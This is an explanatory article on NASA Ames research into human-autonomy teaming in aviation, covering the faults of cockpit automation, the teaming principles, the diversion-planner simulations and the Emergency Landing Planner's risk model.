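# NASA's Human-Autonomy Teaming Principles for Aviation and the Simulations That Tested Them

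## The problems with cockpit automation that led NASA to teaming

Human-autonomy teaming is a way of designing automated systems so that people and software coordinate as teammates towards shared goals. A group at NASA's Ames Research Center in California did much to develop the idea in aviation. From about 2016 its researchers set out principles for such teams, built them into a planner that recommends airports for flights that cannot go on to their destination, and tested the planner with airline dispatchers and pilots in simulators. The group had originally wanted to know whether an airliner could fly with one pilot instead of two, but people had trouble with the automation its researchers wrote for that purpose.

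In *Human-Automation Teaming*, their own account of the research, Battiste, Lachter and colleagues call a person and a capable machine a team only when the two cooperate and coordinate to reach a goal. In their early work, they saw firsthand how most cockpit automation falls short of that standard.

### Dispatchers and diversions

A dispatcher is the airline employee who plans flights from the ground and follows them while they are in the air. The dispatcher shares responsibility for each flight with its captain, and both must agree to any change to the flight plan. A dispatcher usually follows several flights at once. Battiste and colleagues note that when one of them needs to divert, dispatchers often hand their other flights to coworkers and give that crew their full attention.

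A diversion is a landing at an airport other than the planned one. *Developing a General Framework for Human Autonomy Teaming* (Lachter, Brandt and Shively, 2017) lists events that can cause one, including bad weather, the loss of an engine, a cabin fire, a faulty radar altimeter and a passenger's heart attack. NASA calls events like these, which fall outside normal operation, "off-nominal".

The best airport depends on which of these has happened. If there is a fire in the cabin, landing quickly matters more than almost anything else. If the anti-skid brakes have failed, the crew can fly further, and probably should if that gets them a longer runway. If someone has a heart attack, the drive from the runway to a hospital matters as well as the flight. If nobody is in danger, the airline also considers whether mechanics at the airport can repair the aircraft, whether the terminal can look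 after the passengers, and whether they can catch a connection. Somebody has to weigh these factors while the weather at each candidate airport keeps changing, and two competent people can choose different airports. A computer's recommendation is therefore hard to judge without knowing which factors it prioritized.

### One pilot in the air, help on the ground

*Human Autonomy Teaming Architecture (Philosophy)* (Shively, 2021) gives lower costs and a shortage of pilots as reasons for taking a pilot out of the cockpit. NASA began with a meeting of specialists on whether single-pilot airliners were feasible. Attendees generally thought cost was the main motive, but they disagreed on whether the savings would ever appear.

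They agreed more readily about the obstacles, which were workload and redundancy. Workload is the effort and attention a job demands relative to what the person doing it can give. Two pilots split the work of an emergency, but a single pilot would have to handle all of it. A second pilot also provides redundancy by checking the first and taking over if needed, and aircraft certification relies on that. They settled on two possible substitutes for the second pilot, more automation on board or support from people elsewhere, and NASA pursued both. Its plan gave the lone pilot a helper at a ground station, where one operator, similar to a dispatcher, follows many aircraft and can assist any of them. The plan makes economic sense only if each operator covers many aircraft, because with one operator per aircraft, each flight would still need two people.

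Regulators do not allow any of this on airliners today. EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, concluded in 2025 that safety equal to that of two-pilot crews "cannot be sufficiently demonstrated" with present cockpits, even where one pilot is alone only during the cruise. EASA's *European Plan for Aviation Safety (EPAS)* (2026) lists the related rulemaking task, now about "smart cockpits", as on hold. The US Code of Federal Regulations (2010) requires at least two pilots in an airline crew, and a copy of the rule checked in February 2026 by CustomsMobile, a website that republishes federal regulations, has the same minimum.

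NASA's first three experiments mostly studied the people. In the first, ten two-pilot crews flew diversion scenarios both side by side and from separate stations. When separated, the pilots couldn't see each other nod in acknowledgment, and they seemed less sure who had control of the aircraft or who was entering an altitude. In the second, eighteen crews tried replacements for those cues, including a video link and indicators of who held which job. With the indicators, they communicated more and shared more information relevant to the decision. But when a captain asked an operator for help, the operator stopped rerouting the other aircraft, so the researchers concluded that a flight in trouble needs its own operator. The third experiment, with thirty-five airline pilots, compared helpers who had already been following flights from the ground with helpers who took over the troubled flight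 without having followed it beforehand, and found no difference in performance. Battiste and colleagues infer that good displays let people catch up fairly quickly. That may be right, though measures too coarse to detect a difference could produce the same result.

### Four faults

For one operator to follow a fleet, software has to do much of the monitoring and some of the reasoning. Human-factors researchers had known for decades what tends to go wrong when software takes on this work. *Human Autonomy Integration*, a 2015 NASA presentation by Shively, attributes these problems to a design habit in which engineers automate whatever is feasible, assume it will work as planned, and leave people the "leftover" tasks. Those tasks consist of waiting and then handling whatever the engineers could not automate.

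Two years later, Lachter and colleagues listed four problems that they hoped teaming would fix. They drew all four from earlier research on automation, not from measurements at their own ground station.

Automation is *brittle* when it works well across a range of situations but needs a person's help at the edge of that range. According to Battiste and colleagues, this happens either because engineers never foresaw a condition or because they knew about it but found no way to handle it, in which case the manual tells the pilot to take control. Either way, people find themselves in a tricky situation, often with little idea of how they got there.

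Their example of the planned kind of handover is Air France 447, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris in June 2009. Over the Atlantic, ice crystals blocked its airspeed probes, and the autopilot disconnected, as it was designed to do when the speed readings became unreliable. Two co-pilots who had been monitoring a night cruise now had to fly by hand at high altitude, with instruments that disagreed. They stalled the aircraft, and all 228 people on board died. The accident had other causes too, including how little practice airline pilots got at flying manually at that height, but it clearly illustrates the handover problem because the autopilot, working as designed, handed over control when the crew was least ready to take it.

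Automation is *opaque* when its interface does not let people understand or follow what it is doing. Pilots can hardly use a system well if they don't know which mode it is in or roughly how its logic works. Battiste and colleagues cite early fly-by-wire aircraft, in which a computer sits between the pilot's controls and the control surfaces. Test pilots had little trust in these systems because they could not see how the systems worked.

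That example involves *miscalibrated trust*, which is trust that doesn't match how reliable the automation is. Researchers call it misuse when people trust a system too much and follow it when it is wrong, and disuse when they trust it too little and ignore it when it is right. Lachter and colleagues cite work that traces real accidents to both. So when a study reports that people trusted a system more, that alone doesn't show an improvement. A friendlier display, for example, would make things worse if it led dispatchers to accept bad recommendations.

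The last fault is the loss of situation awareness in people who are *out of the loop*. Situation awareness means knowing what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next, and people maintain it partly by doing the work. Lachter and colleagues describe a trade-off in which automation improves performance and reduces workload while it runs, but when it fails, people often recover worse than they would have with less of it. This is the most awkward of the four faults for a designer because better automation leaves its users with less to do and less practice at taking over.

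NASA had some evidence of its own from a simulation of drone operations that Shively reports. Pilots answered air traffic control commands through one of three interfaces: a stick and throttle, an autopilot with quick inputs, or a system that let them steer only by editing the waypoints of a programmed route. The waypoint interface, the most automated, produced significantly worse results on every measured component of the pilots' response. This fits the out-of-the-loop account but doesn't prove it, because some of the difference must come from the extra time it takes to edit a route rather than dial in a heading.

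More recent evidence comes from European research on reduced crews. Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025), in *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, draw on a simulator experiment in which one pilot rested during the cruise while the other flew alone. When a problem cut the rest short, crews reported difficulty working together again, partly because the resting pilot had just woken up and partly because that pilot had been out of the loop for so long. The experiment had few participants, and the experimenters gave them no set procedure for briefing the returning pilot, so a good briefing might remove some of the difficulty. Still, these were trained pilots returning to a colleague who could explain the situation, which is much more help than a pilot gets from an autopilot that disconnects.

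The faults also make one another worse. Pilots could cope with brittle automation if they could see its limits in advance, but opaque automation hides those limits, and a pilot who hasn't been following the flight has no other way to anticipate them. Shively later attributed all four faults to a single arrangement, in which the person deals with the aircraft only through the automation. He proposed that the person and the automation both work on the problem and communicate about it. His diagnosis is attractive but broad, and a designer can't tell from it which parts of that communication would help, or how much.

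### The fourth experiment

The group encountered these problems in its own software during the fourth experiment in the reduced-crew programme. After studying whether someone on the ground could do a pilot's job for one aircraft, the group tested whether an operator could keep up with a fleet. The operators could no longer take control of an aircraft, but with more automation to help them, they did some of a second pilot's work, such as monitoring.

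Operators relied mainly on two pieces of software. The first gathered weather data, air traffic control clearances, aircraft positions and cockpit alerts, and placed warnings in order of priority on a list of all the flights. The second was a diversion planner, an earlier version of which the group had made for emergencies and used in the previous two experiments. The group extended the planner to show the current airport weather broadcast and mark which of several risks applied to each possible airport, and renamed it the Autonomous Constrained Flight Planner (ACFP). Operators could also ask it to rate an airport it had not recommended, and could change how much weight it gave to various factors.

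Five certified dispatchers and five commercial airline pilots took part. Each ran two one-hour scenarios with about six diversions per scenario, which is a very demanding rate for someone used to real operations.

According to Battiste and colleagues, both groups were very positive about the ground station, agreed that it integrated information well, and found that the alerts reduced the work of monitoring. One participant called the planner "outstanding" and especially liked being able to check its recommendation against the airport weather broadcast. Dispatchers were eager for the extra tools, but pilots worried about interruptions from the ground. The voice functions were a clearer failure, because speech recognition was too unreliable for operators to make full use of it and the synthetic voice talked over both the operator and the pilot.

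The most important complaint was about the risk ratings. One participant said, "I was not always sure what the tool was prioritizing: weather, distance, or time", and reported leaning "more toward a personal judgment" as a result.

The planner's opacity led this user to something close to disuse. That is a little surprising, because operators could already adjust the weight of each factor. Evidently, letting operators change the priorities is not enough to make them clear. Users were happy with the planner where they could check its work, as they could with the weather, and relied on their own judgment where they could not.

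For this experiment, Battiste and colleagues report only what ten people thought of a first build, with no comparison condition and no scores. They also don't report whether the participant's personal judgement led to worse airports than the planner's ranking would have. Not using the ranking was a mistake only if the ranking was right, and the participant may have been right instead. So the experiment cannot show that the planner improved decisions, or that distrust of it made them worse. It is better evidence of where users got stuck, which is what a prototype evaluation is meant to find. Battiste and colleagues also say that participants expressed similar distrust of the automation, and uncertainty about the reasons for its suggestions, as the group put more automation into its ground stations.

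Shively was already calling for "collaborative teammates" in 2015, but the complaint gave the group a specific problem to fix. Dispatchers share responsibility for the flight, so they could not accept the planner's recommendations, even good ones, without knowing the reasoning behind them. For the next version of the ground station, the researchers therefore took the principles of transparency, two-way communication and human direction of the automation from the way good airline crews work together.

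## What the principles say and where they come from

### Learning from airline crews

In the early decades of air transport, most accidents came from mechanical failure, and airlines wanted captains who could cope alone. Jet engines and better instruments then made aircraft reliable, and by the 1970s most new accidents involved the crew, according to Shively, Lachter and colleagues in *Crew Resource Management for Automated Teammates (CRM-A)*. In 1972 the crew of Eastern Air Lines flight 401 concentrated so hard on a faulty landing-gear light that nobody noticed the aircraft descending into the Everglades. In 1978 United Airlines flight 173 ran out of fuel near Portland, Oregon, while its captain worked on a landing-gear problem. The other crew members knew fuel was low but did not get the captain to act on it.

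A NASA simulator study by H. P. Ruffell Smith, published the following year, linked a captain's leadership and communication style to the whole crew's performance. During the 1980s, industry and government developed crew resource management (CRM) training, which teaches crews to communicate, share work and check one another. Pilots did not much like the early courses, which borrowed heavily from business-school management seminars and assessed their personalities. Over two decades, trainers shifted their focus from attitudes to behaviour that an instructor can watch and grade in a simulator.

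That change made CRM much more useful to software designers, because they can program a procedure into a flight planner but not an attitude. In one CRM procedure, "verbalize, verify, monitor", a pilot states an intended action, such as a right turn, before taking it. A colleague checks that it fits the plan, and both then watch whether the aircraft does it. Software can display an intended action, wait for confirmation and report the result. CRM is also based on the assumption that everybody makes mistakes, and much of it is about catching them. A designer who applies that assumption to software will plan for wrong recommendations from it as well as try to prevent them.

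Battiste and colleagues tie each of their principles to a habit of good crews. Crew members understand what the others are doing and why, so automation should be transparent. People with different information discuss how to reach their goals, so communication should run both ways. Somebody is responsible for the final decision, so the human should direct the automation. Other researchers have adapted a scheme that rates pilots' teamwork by observable behaviour. *Using a Crew Resource Management Framework to Develop Human-Autonomy Teaming Measures* proposes similar measures for teams that include software.

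### Transparency

Transparency means that the automation shows what it is doing, why, and how confident it is, in terms the operator uses. Brandt, Lachter and colleagues, in *A Human-Autonomy Teaming Approach for a Flight-Following Task*, say the automation should explain its reasoning in language that matches the operator's mental picture of the job. Shively later divided transparency into three levels: what the system is doing, why, and what to expect next. In a diversion, for example, the planner might show that it recommends Denver, that a storm has closed the original destination and Denver has the best runway in range, and that the aircraft will land in 25 minutes with an hour of fuel left.

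Lachter and colleagues expect a displayed rationale to make the automation less opaque and to help people judge when to trust it. A dispatcher who sees that the planner based a recommendation on a two-hour-old weather report can discount it and still accept the next one. Without the rationale, the dispatcher could only judge the planner as a whole by its past record. A stated confidence level also helps the dispatcher judge how much to trust a recommendation when the data are fine but the outcome is uncertain.

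An explanation helps a pilot catch an error only if the error shows in the explanation. If the planner's database lists the wrong runway length, an explanation that cites that length will make a bad recommendation look better. Shively calls deciding how much information to give the "Goldilocks" problem, because too little confuses pilots and too much overloads them. Reading also takes time, which pilots may not have in an emergency. Shively gives no rule for finding the right amount.

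### Two-way communication and shared goals

Bi-directional communication means the human and the automation can exchange goals, information, options and reasons. Cockpit automation already gives pilots plenty of information but few ways to respond. Shively's examples are questions a captain might ask a first officer: why did you choose A, what about B, how sure are you, and how close was B? The human can also supply facts the software lacks, for example that an airport has poor emergency medical care nearby.

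Lachter and colleagues propose negotiation as a remedy for brittleness because it adds "a layer of human flexibility" to the system. If the planner's programmers never thought about hospitals, it may divert a flight with a heart patient to the wrong city, but a dispatcher who can object and ask for another option might catch the mistake. They also expect people who discuss decisions with the automation to stay in the loop. Both claims are plausible for a diversion, where the crew usually has time to think and the dispatcher often knows something useful. They are much weaker for an accident like Air France 447, where there was no proposal from the autopilot to discuss and the crew had a little over four minutes before the aircraft hit the water.

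Lachter and colleagues also list shared goals, shared plans and an agreed division of responsibility, which give the operator and the program something to negotiate about. To share a goal, the operator states it and the program stores it, so that the program can check whether the current plan still meets it. If the goal is to get a sick passenger to hospital within the hour, a headwind that adds ten minutes could justify a warning, whereas a program that stores only the route would just show a later arrival time.

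Crews share goals and plans partly through briefings, and Shively and colleagues suggest briefing the automation as well. The flight plan is already digital, so sharing it is easy, but the crew would need a new interface to enter everything else they normally discuss, such as alternate airports, the weather and anything that worries them.

### Delegation by the operator

An operator-directed interface lets the human decide which tasks the automation does and change those assignments during the flight. Brandt and colleagues present it as an answer to the out-of-the-loop problem. An operator who assigns the tasks should know who is doing what, and can take a task back before losing track of it.

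*Application of Human-Autonomy Teaming (HAT) Patterns to Reduced Crew Operations (RCO)* (Shively, Brandt and colleagues, 2016) works through an example in which a flight from San Francisco to Boston has one pilot on board and a dispatcher following it from the ground. The aircraft's automation detects a fuel imbalance and alerts both of them. The pilot asks for a diagnosis, and the software reports a leak in the left tank. The pilot then asks it to manage the fuel, so it opens the crossfeed valve between the two sides and turns off the right-hand pumps, which makes the engines draw from the leaking tank. The pilot tells the dispatcher that the flight needs to divert. The dispatcher gets a route from a planner and sends it to the pilot, who inspects it and agrees. The pilot then has the software arrange the change with air traffic control and tells it to execute the plan.

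After the first alert, the software starts each task only when a person requests it. The order of the requests also matters. In 2001 the crew of Air Transat flight 236 saw a fuel imbalance over the Atlantic and opened the crossfeed valve before they had established that there was a leak, so fuel from the good side drained out through the leak. A pilot who asks for a diagnosis before delegating the remedy is less likely to make that mistake, provided the diagnosis is right. The 2016 example doesn't test whether the diagnosis is right, because nobody in it asks how sure the software is about the left tank or what else could explain the reading.

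Lachter and colleagues chose *adaptable* automation, in which the person adjusts the division of work, over *adaptive* automation, in which the software adjusts it. Adaptive software watches the operator, estimates workload or intentions, and takes over tasks when the operator seems overloaded. The group's list of principles includes "minimized intent inferencing", and the 2016 slides put "NOT" in capitals before "intent inferencing".

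A wrong guess by the software would give a busy operator a second problem, and even a right guess can cause trouble. Suppose the software correctly detects that a pilot is overloaded and takes over the radio. An alert would interrupt the overloaded pilot, but without one the pilot wouldn't know who is answering the controllers. Shively and colleagues raise this difficulty in their CRM paper and suggest that the operator make the change instead, using a spoken command, a button or a dial. The operator then chooses when the change happens and knows that it has.

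The drawback is that pilots have the least time to reassign tasks when reassigning them would help most, and an unconscious pilot can't reassign them at all. Shively and colleagues accept that automation may need authority to take control from an incapacitated pilot, or in extreme cases from one who has left the flight plan without a plausible explanation. By 2021 Shively had also conceded that operator-directed interfaces require some guessing about intent. His example of directing the automation is a pilot taking the stick to fly the aircraft, but the software still has to work out whether the pilot wants full control or only a brief correction.

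### How the list changed

The 2016 slides list three critical elements: collaboration, a pilot-directed interface, and levels of automation that depend on context. Context included time pressure, the weather and the user's expertise. Letting circumstances set the level of automation is close to the adaptive approach that the slides reject, which may be why context later became an input to the software instead of a principle. That September, *Bi-Directional Communication* (Shively, 2016) described two-way communication as a critical component of teaming.

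In April 2017, Lachter and colleagues listed eight items in a talk whose abstract names only two key tenets, bi-directional communication and operator-directed authority. Brandt and colleagues used the three principles that became standard. A year later, Battiste and colleagues kept three but renamed the last one "operator directed execution".

| Date | Source | Principles |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Shively and colleagues | Collaboration; pilot-directed interface; levels of automation that depend on context |
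| April 2017 | Lachter and colleagues | Transparency; communication of rationale; communication of confidence; shared language; shared goals; shared plans; agreed allocation of responsibility; minimized intent inferencing |
| 2017 | Brandt and colleagues | Bi-directional communication; transparency; operator-directed interface |
| 2018 | Battiste and colleagues | Transparency; bi-directional communication; operator-directed execution |
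| 2021 | Shively | Bi-directional communication; transparency; operator-directed interface; shared situation awareness; meaningful human control |

The 2018 wording is ambiguous because Battiste and colleagues say that only the human can execute the final action, but also that automation may sometimes act autonomously on tasks the human has delegated. The two statements are consistent only if "final action" means something like committing the aircraft to a new destination and excludes the many small actions along the way.

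Before the 2021 version, Shively (2017), in *Tech Activity Update US (NASA) HAT-MAPP*, had listed shared situation awareness as something the three principles require. Shively also asks how a designer could ensure it or measure it continually, and leaves both questions open. The 2021 version calls for a shared model of how the system works, of outside influences on it, and of the current situation.

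The main addition was meaningful human control, which Shively defines as people being able to make informed choices in time to influence the automation, and so bring about an effect they want or prevent one they don't. An emergency stop button alone doesn't meet this definition. He proposed a questionnaire in which operators rate, from 1 to 7, whether they had enough response options, enough time, a good enough interface, the information they needed and a low enough workload. A final question asks whether they felt able to exert meaningful control. These are sensible questions, but they measure whether operators feel in control, so an operator who trusts the automation too much could give it the highest ratings.

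### Working agreements and the "HAT agent"

Airline pilots who have never met can form a crew quickly because they have trained on the same standard operating procedures. Shively and colleagues propose *working agreements* as the equivalent for software. A working agreement is a package of goals, procedures and responsibilities that people write in advance and can put into effect quickly. The responsibilities can depend on conditions. For example, the automation might follow a route by itself until it detects a hazard, then prompt the operator to decide whether to continue.

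Agreements can also keep the automation from becoming a nuisance. The wind shifts constantly, and a planner might otherwise propose a new route every time. An agreement can restrict proposals to those that reduce cost or risk by more than a set amount, or let the software make small changes without approval. The group's definitions of working agreements and plays overlap considerably. Roughly, an agreement specifies who does what under which conditions, and a play is a named plan that an operator can call.

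In his 2021 talk, Shively described three settings for such an agreement. Under "Auto", the software acts and then informs the operator. Under "Veto", it presents a solution and carries it out unless the operator intervenes. Under "Select", it offers several options and the operator chooses. An airline could begin with Select and move towards Auto as the software improved and people came to trust it, without reorganizing the work. Shively calls this "a path to full autonomy", which is in tension with meaningful human control. Veto looks especially risky because an operator who follows thirty aircraft may fail to intervene only because they haven't looked at the proposed solution.

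Writing these functions again for every piece of automation would take a lot of work, so the group sketched a "HAT agent", a layer of software between the operator and whatever automation does the technical calculations. According to Battiste and colleagues, nobody yet knew whether one agent could add teamwork to many kinds of automation.

In the sketch, the operator can ask the agent to compare A with B, or ask "why?" or "what if?". The agent sends requests to the automation and returns alternatives, with their predicted outcomes, the reasoning behind them and a level of confidence. It also stores plays, each of which includes a goal, the risks to that goal and ways to reduce them. The agent polls the automation for those risks so that it can alert the operator unprompted.

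The agent also has a scratch pad for the operator's own plan. A dispatcher could enter a different route and see its estimated risk, fuel use and arrival time before anyone commits to it. This reverses the usual arrangement, in which the software proposes and the person approves. Shively and colleagues say that to make good decisions, crew members must evaluate one another's options, explain their own and compare the alternatives, and that current automation typically can't do any of these.

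The agent also needs etiquette rules on when to interrupt. The group had learned this in its fourth experiment, where a synthetic voice talked over people. The sketch makes the rules depend on context, such as the operator's time pressure, but doesn't say what the rules are. Shively and colleagues point out that a first officer can touch an inattentive captain on the shoulder, and they leave the question of what software should do instead to further research.

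The company Human Automation Teaming Solutions built an agent of this kind for NASA's ground station. Ho, Johnson and colleagues (2017) named it R-HATS in *Application of Human-Autonomy Teaming to an Advanced Ground Station*. When an operator calls a play, R-HATS identifies the tasks involved, such as finding diversion airports and sending new routes to aircraft, and can carry them out itself when that is "safe and appropriate". This gives the software more freedom than the 2018 principle seems to allow, and the results depend heavily on how well its programmers defined "safe and appropriate".

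### A conversation in five steps

Lachter and colleagues also tried to describe two-way communication in a form that designers in other fields could reuse. They worked with Gilles Coppin, a member of a NATO working group on human-autonomy teaming, and used the idea of a *design pattern*, which pairs a common problem with a common solution. The idea comes from architecture, where a raised walkway is one solution to pedestrians' discomfort around cars, and programmers later adopted it.

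Their pattern takes a human and an automated system from a problem to a decision. For a passenger who has a heart attack, it would go roughly like this:

1. **Identify the problem.** Either side can do this. Software might detect that a storm has closed an airport, but a person has to report the heart attack.
2. **Analyse the problem.** The two sides exchange their assessments, for example of how soon the passenger needs a hospital.
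3. **Generate options.** Each side can suggest airports and state constraints. A constraint rules an option out, as when the runway is too short or the airport is beyond the aircraft's fuel range.
4. **Analyse the options.** Each side can state weights, which say how much each factor counts. One weight might settle how many extra minutes in the air a better hospital is worth. Each side also gives its rationale and its confidence.
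5. **Select an option.** The agreed division of authority determines who makes the choice.

In this pattern, the human and the automation go through the same steps. Designers more often divide the functions of a job between people and machines, but two pilots duplicate some of each other's thinking so that one can catch the other's mistakes. For a pilot flying alone, software that works on the same problem might replace part of that check. The check would work better if the pilot formed a view before seeing the planner's answer, because people who see a recommendation first tend to stay close to it, but the pattern doesn't specify that order.

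Lachter and colleagues warn that it may not apply in urgent situations or with automation that lacks structure, such as neural networks.

For urgent situations, they propose negotiating in advance by writing plays. A driver could decide before leaving home that the navigation system may switch between motorways freely but must ask before using back streets. Plays work well for situations people can foresee, but brittleness does the most damage in unforeseen situations, for which nobody will have written a play.

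NASA's planner scores runways, weather and other factors separately, so its programmers can explain a ranking by displaying those scores. A neural network is harder to explain because it produces its answer from a very large set of learned numbers, and usually no single number represents runway length. Current language models will answer "why?" in good English, but the answer helps a dispatcher judge the recommendation only if it describes how the model actually produced that recommendation. NASA tested its principles on automation that is unusually easy to explain, so good results with the planner would not show that the same approach works for learned systems.

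Lachter and colleagues used thought experiments about cameras and car navigation to check how far the principles generalize, and concluded that they seem to apply to a wide variety of automation. This is weak evidence, since the group picked the examples itself and didn't build either system. Designers have kept using patterns, though. *Designing by Degree* (van Tuijn, van Dijk and colleagues, 2026) combines patterns for teams with levels of automation to give designers a shared language.

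### Tool or teammate?

Whether this kind of software counts as a teammate is open to question. *Human-Animal Teaming as a Model for Human-AI-Robot Teaming* reports much debate about what separates a teammate from a tool. According to the paper, most people distinguish the two by autonomy. An autonomous teammate can behave with intention, set its own goals and respond without human direction, while automation does what its programmers wrote.

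By that standard, NASA's planner is a tool. Battiste and colleagues more or less admit this when they write that their agent "only mimics intelligence", because programmers supplied the knowledge it presents. The principles also leave the goals and the final decisions to the operator, so even a planner that followed them perfectly would remain a tool rather than a teammate in this sense.

Human teams may also be a misleading model. The 2016 slides open with a list of what makes a team effective. Some items, such as unity of purpose, have a rough equivalent in software, but others, such as a relaxed atmosphere and freedom to express feelings, do not. The comparison with human teams gives no rule for deciding which features to copy. The slides also list "shared fate" as a characteristic of human-autonomy teams, with a question mark after it. The question mark is reasonable, because a first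 officer who lets a bad decision pass may die as a result, while the planner has nothing to lose.

This matters most when the software flags no problem with a plan. If an experienced first officer hears a plan and doesn't object, the captain can take some comfort. If software flags no problem, the plan may be fine, or it may involve something the programmers never considered. A dispatcher who thinks of the planner as a colleague is more likely to take its silence as a colleague's approval and so trust it too much, which is one of the faults teaming should cure. Human-sounding language could make this worse. For one of the group's experiments, according to Shively, the planner's messages after a bad recommendation included an apology and the words "I will perform better this time". Such a message could restore trust even if nobody had fixed the fault.

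Shared goals are also harder to define than they sound. *‘Human-AI Teaming’*, a review of a US National Academies report, cites the committee's remark that the meaning of goal alignment is unclear, partly because goals come in layers. Even without software, a captain, a dispatcher and an airline can disagree about how much delay a safer airport is worth, and the planner has only the priorities that somebody gives it.

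The simplest reply is to define "team" more loosely. Shively and colleagues require only that people and automated systems depend on each other and must collaborate and coordinate to complete a task, not that they have feelings or a shared fate. This is a good way to avoid the objection, but it makes the word less informative. A pilot and an ordinary autopilot might count as a team, even though the group developed its principles because ordinary automation was not good enough.

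Johnson and Vera (2019) argue in *No AI Is an Island* that designers should concentrate on interdependence, because models of teamwork differ in many ways but consistently include it. Their example is a piece of music played as a duet. The notes are the same as in a solo version, but the players also have to coordinate, and either one can ruin the performance. Some forms of interdependence are required, as when one party can't start until the other has finished. Others are opportunistic, such as a warning about something unexpected, which is helpful but not necessary.

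Johnson and Vera name three properties that let people and machines manage these relationships. *Observability* means others can see a team member's relevant state and knowledge. *Predictability* means others can rely on that member's intentions when planning their own actions. *Directability* means others can influence what that member does. Observability and predictability largely overlap with NASA's transparency, and directability resembles its operator-directed interface. But Johnson and Vera apply all three properties in both directions, so the machine must also be able to observe and predict the person. This is in tension with NASA's aim of minimizing guesses about intent, unless people tell the machine what they are planning.

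Johnson and Vera also reverse the habit of designing the software first and leaving people whatever tasks remain. They would first work out how people and software depend on each other, then use that to decide what the software must be able to do. This avoids the question of whether a machine is really a teammate, because two parties can depend on each other even if only one of them has feelings, a career or a life to lose.

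Johnson and Vera also argue against simply replacing people with machines. Accident statistics include pilots' errors but omit the problems pilots solve. They cite a 2013 report by the Flight Deck Automation Working Group in which airline pilots reported resolving a safety-critical situation on one flight in five. The figure is self-reported, and "safety-critical" can cover a lot, but even a much lower rate would mean that pilots prevent far more accidents than they cause.

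Another of their examples is now out of date. In 2019 they contrasted Tesla, which designed its driver assistance around a human driver and had sold it for years, with Waymo, which tried to eliminate the driver and had no commercial product. Waymo has since put driverless cars into commercial service in several American cities, so designing for a human partner is not always the quicker route to a working product. Waymo still employs people who give its cars guidance remotely in confusing situations, so the cars and people remain interdependent, although the people are no longer in the driver's seat.

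For a diversion, the idea of interdependence is more useful to a designer than the word "teammate." The interface has to convey the dispatcher's priorities to the planner and the planner's reasons to the dispatcher, because each needs that information.

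## How the flight planner ranks airports and how the principles were built into it

The planner on NASA's ground station began as a cockpit aid for badly damaged aircraft. In July 1989, the rear engine of United Airlines flight 232, a DC-10, broke apart and severed the hydraulic lines, leaving the crew unable to move any control surface. A DC-10 instructor who happened to be on board helped them steer with the thrust of the two remaining engines. The aircraft reached Sioux City, Iowa, but broke up on landing, and 185 of the 296 people on board survived.

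Accidents like this led engineers to develop adaptive controllers, which let a pilot fly a damaged aircraft with ordinary stick movements. The software turns those movements into whatever mix of thrust and control surfaces still works. A pilot who has regained control then has to find somewhere to land, in an aircraft that may turn right more easily than left or need to land much faster than usual. A group at NASA Ames wrote the Emergency Landing Planner (ELP) to compare the possible runways within seconds and show the pilot the best ones. Meuleau, Plaunt and colleagues described it in 2009 in *An Emergency Landing Planner for Damaged Aircraft*.

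### From runways in range to a ranked list

The ELP starts with every runway within about 150 miles, which can mean hundreds of airports. It also needs the aircraft's position, speed, heading, altitude and flight envelope, which is the range of speeds, bank angles and climb or descent rates at which the pilot can still control the aircraft.

The planner then builds a map of obstacles. Terrain is a hard obstacle, so no route may pass through it. Thunderstorms, icing, turbulence, restricted airspace and built-up areas are soft obstacles, which a route may cross at some added risk. Each obstacle is a column with a floor and a ceiling, so a route can sometimes go over or under it.

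Searching this map quickly was hard. The group first divided the air into blocks a mile square and a thousand feet thick, but that made two to three million blocks, and the routes zigzagged because the grid allowed turns only in fixed steps. The group later used a probabilistic roadmap, in which the program scatters points through the airspace, connects each to its neighbours, and searches for the best chain of connections from the aircraft to a runway. Kurklu, Meuleau and colleagues, in *Demonstration of the Emergency Landing Planner*, describe a version with 2,000 points and 400,000 connections, of which the search typically examined about a fifth.

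The search uses A*, a standard method that always extends the most promising partial route. To judge a partial route, the program multiplies the chances of success on the legs so far by an optimistic estimate for the rest, which assumes a straight flight to the runway with no bad weather, then the approach and landing there. Because this estimate is never too low, the program can safely discard a partial route once its estimated chance of success falls below that of a complete route already found. A second search along the chosen route then shortens and smooths it.

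The ELP gives the pilot a list of runways, safest first, in under ten seconds, and can refresh it as the aircraft moves or the weather changes. *Airspace-aware Contingency Landing Planning* (2026) describes a newer, faster planner that averages 2.9 seconds on a laptop when it considers only airspace risk. It can also account for how much an emergency landing would disrupt other traffic, which the ELP's risk model leaves out.

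In one of the 2009 examples, a damaged aircraft is over northeastern Arizona with a line of thunderstorms to its west. The planner ranks runway 03 at Flagstaff first and draws a route around the storms. Runway 21, the same strip approached from the other end, is closer and has better winds, but the aircraft would have to cross the storms to line up with it. If the aircraft's range becomes too short for the detour, the runways at Winslow move to the top. They also do so if the aircraft becomes harder to control, because the routes there are more direct and involve less turning.

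### The risk model

To rank these options, the planner needs a number for each route. It splits a route into straight legs and calculates the chance that the pilot keeps control on each one:

P(leg) = (P(stable) × P(weather)^S)^D

P(stable) is the chance of keeping control for one nautical mile of undisturbed flight, and damage lowers it. P(weather) is the chance that an undamaged aircraft gets safely through one mile of light weather. S is the severity of the weather, from 1 for light to 5 for extreme, and D is the length of the leg in nautical miles. In clear air the weather term drops out. D is an exponent because the pilot has to keep control on every mile, so the chance of doing so falls as the leg gets longer. The planner multiplies the results for all the legs to get a figure for the route, and the 2009 version also multiplies by a penalty for each turn.

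Suppose, with invented numbers, that P(stable) is 0.9999 and P(weather) is 0.999. A direct route has 50 clear miles and 30 miles of weather at severity 2. The chance of keeping control is 0.9999^50, or about 0.995, over the clear part and (0.9999 × 0.999²)^30, or about 0.939, over the stormy part, which makes about 0.934 for the whole route. For a detour of 120 clear miles, it is 0.9999^120, or about 0.988. The detour is 50% longer but cuts the chance of losing control from 6.6% to 1.2%.

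Worse damage can reverse that result. If P(stable) falls to 0.998, the direct route scores about 0.802 and the detour about 0.786, because the extra 40 miles now lower the score more than the storm does. Pilots in the group's later experiment tended to accept long flights in a severely damaged aircraft and did not seem to consider that its handling might deteriorate further.

The group's own starting values would produce much lower scores. It set P(weather) at 0.9, which would give the stormy route in this example a score of about 0.002. It also included a factor of 0.99 per mile for the risk that the aircraft deteriorates further, and that factor alone would give the clear 120-mile detour only a 30% chance. These can't be serious forecasts, but Meuleau and colleagues wanted only a rough ranking of the options and did not intend to show pilots the numbers.

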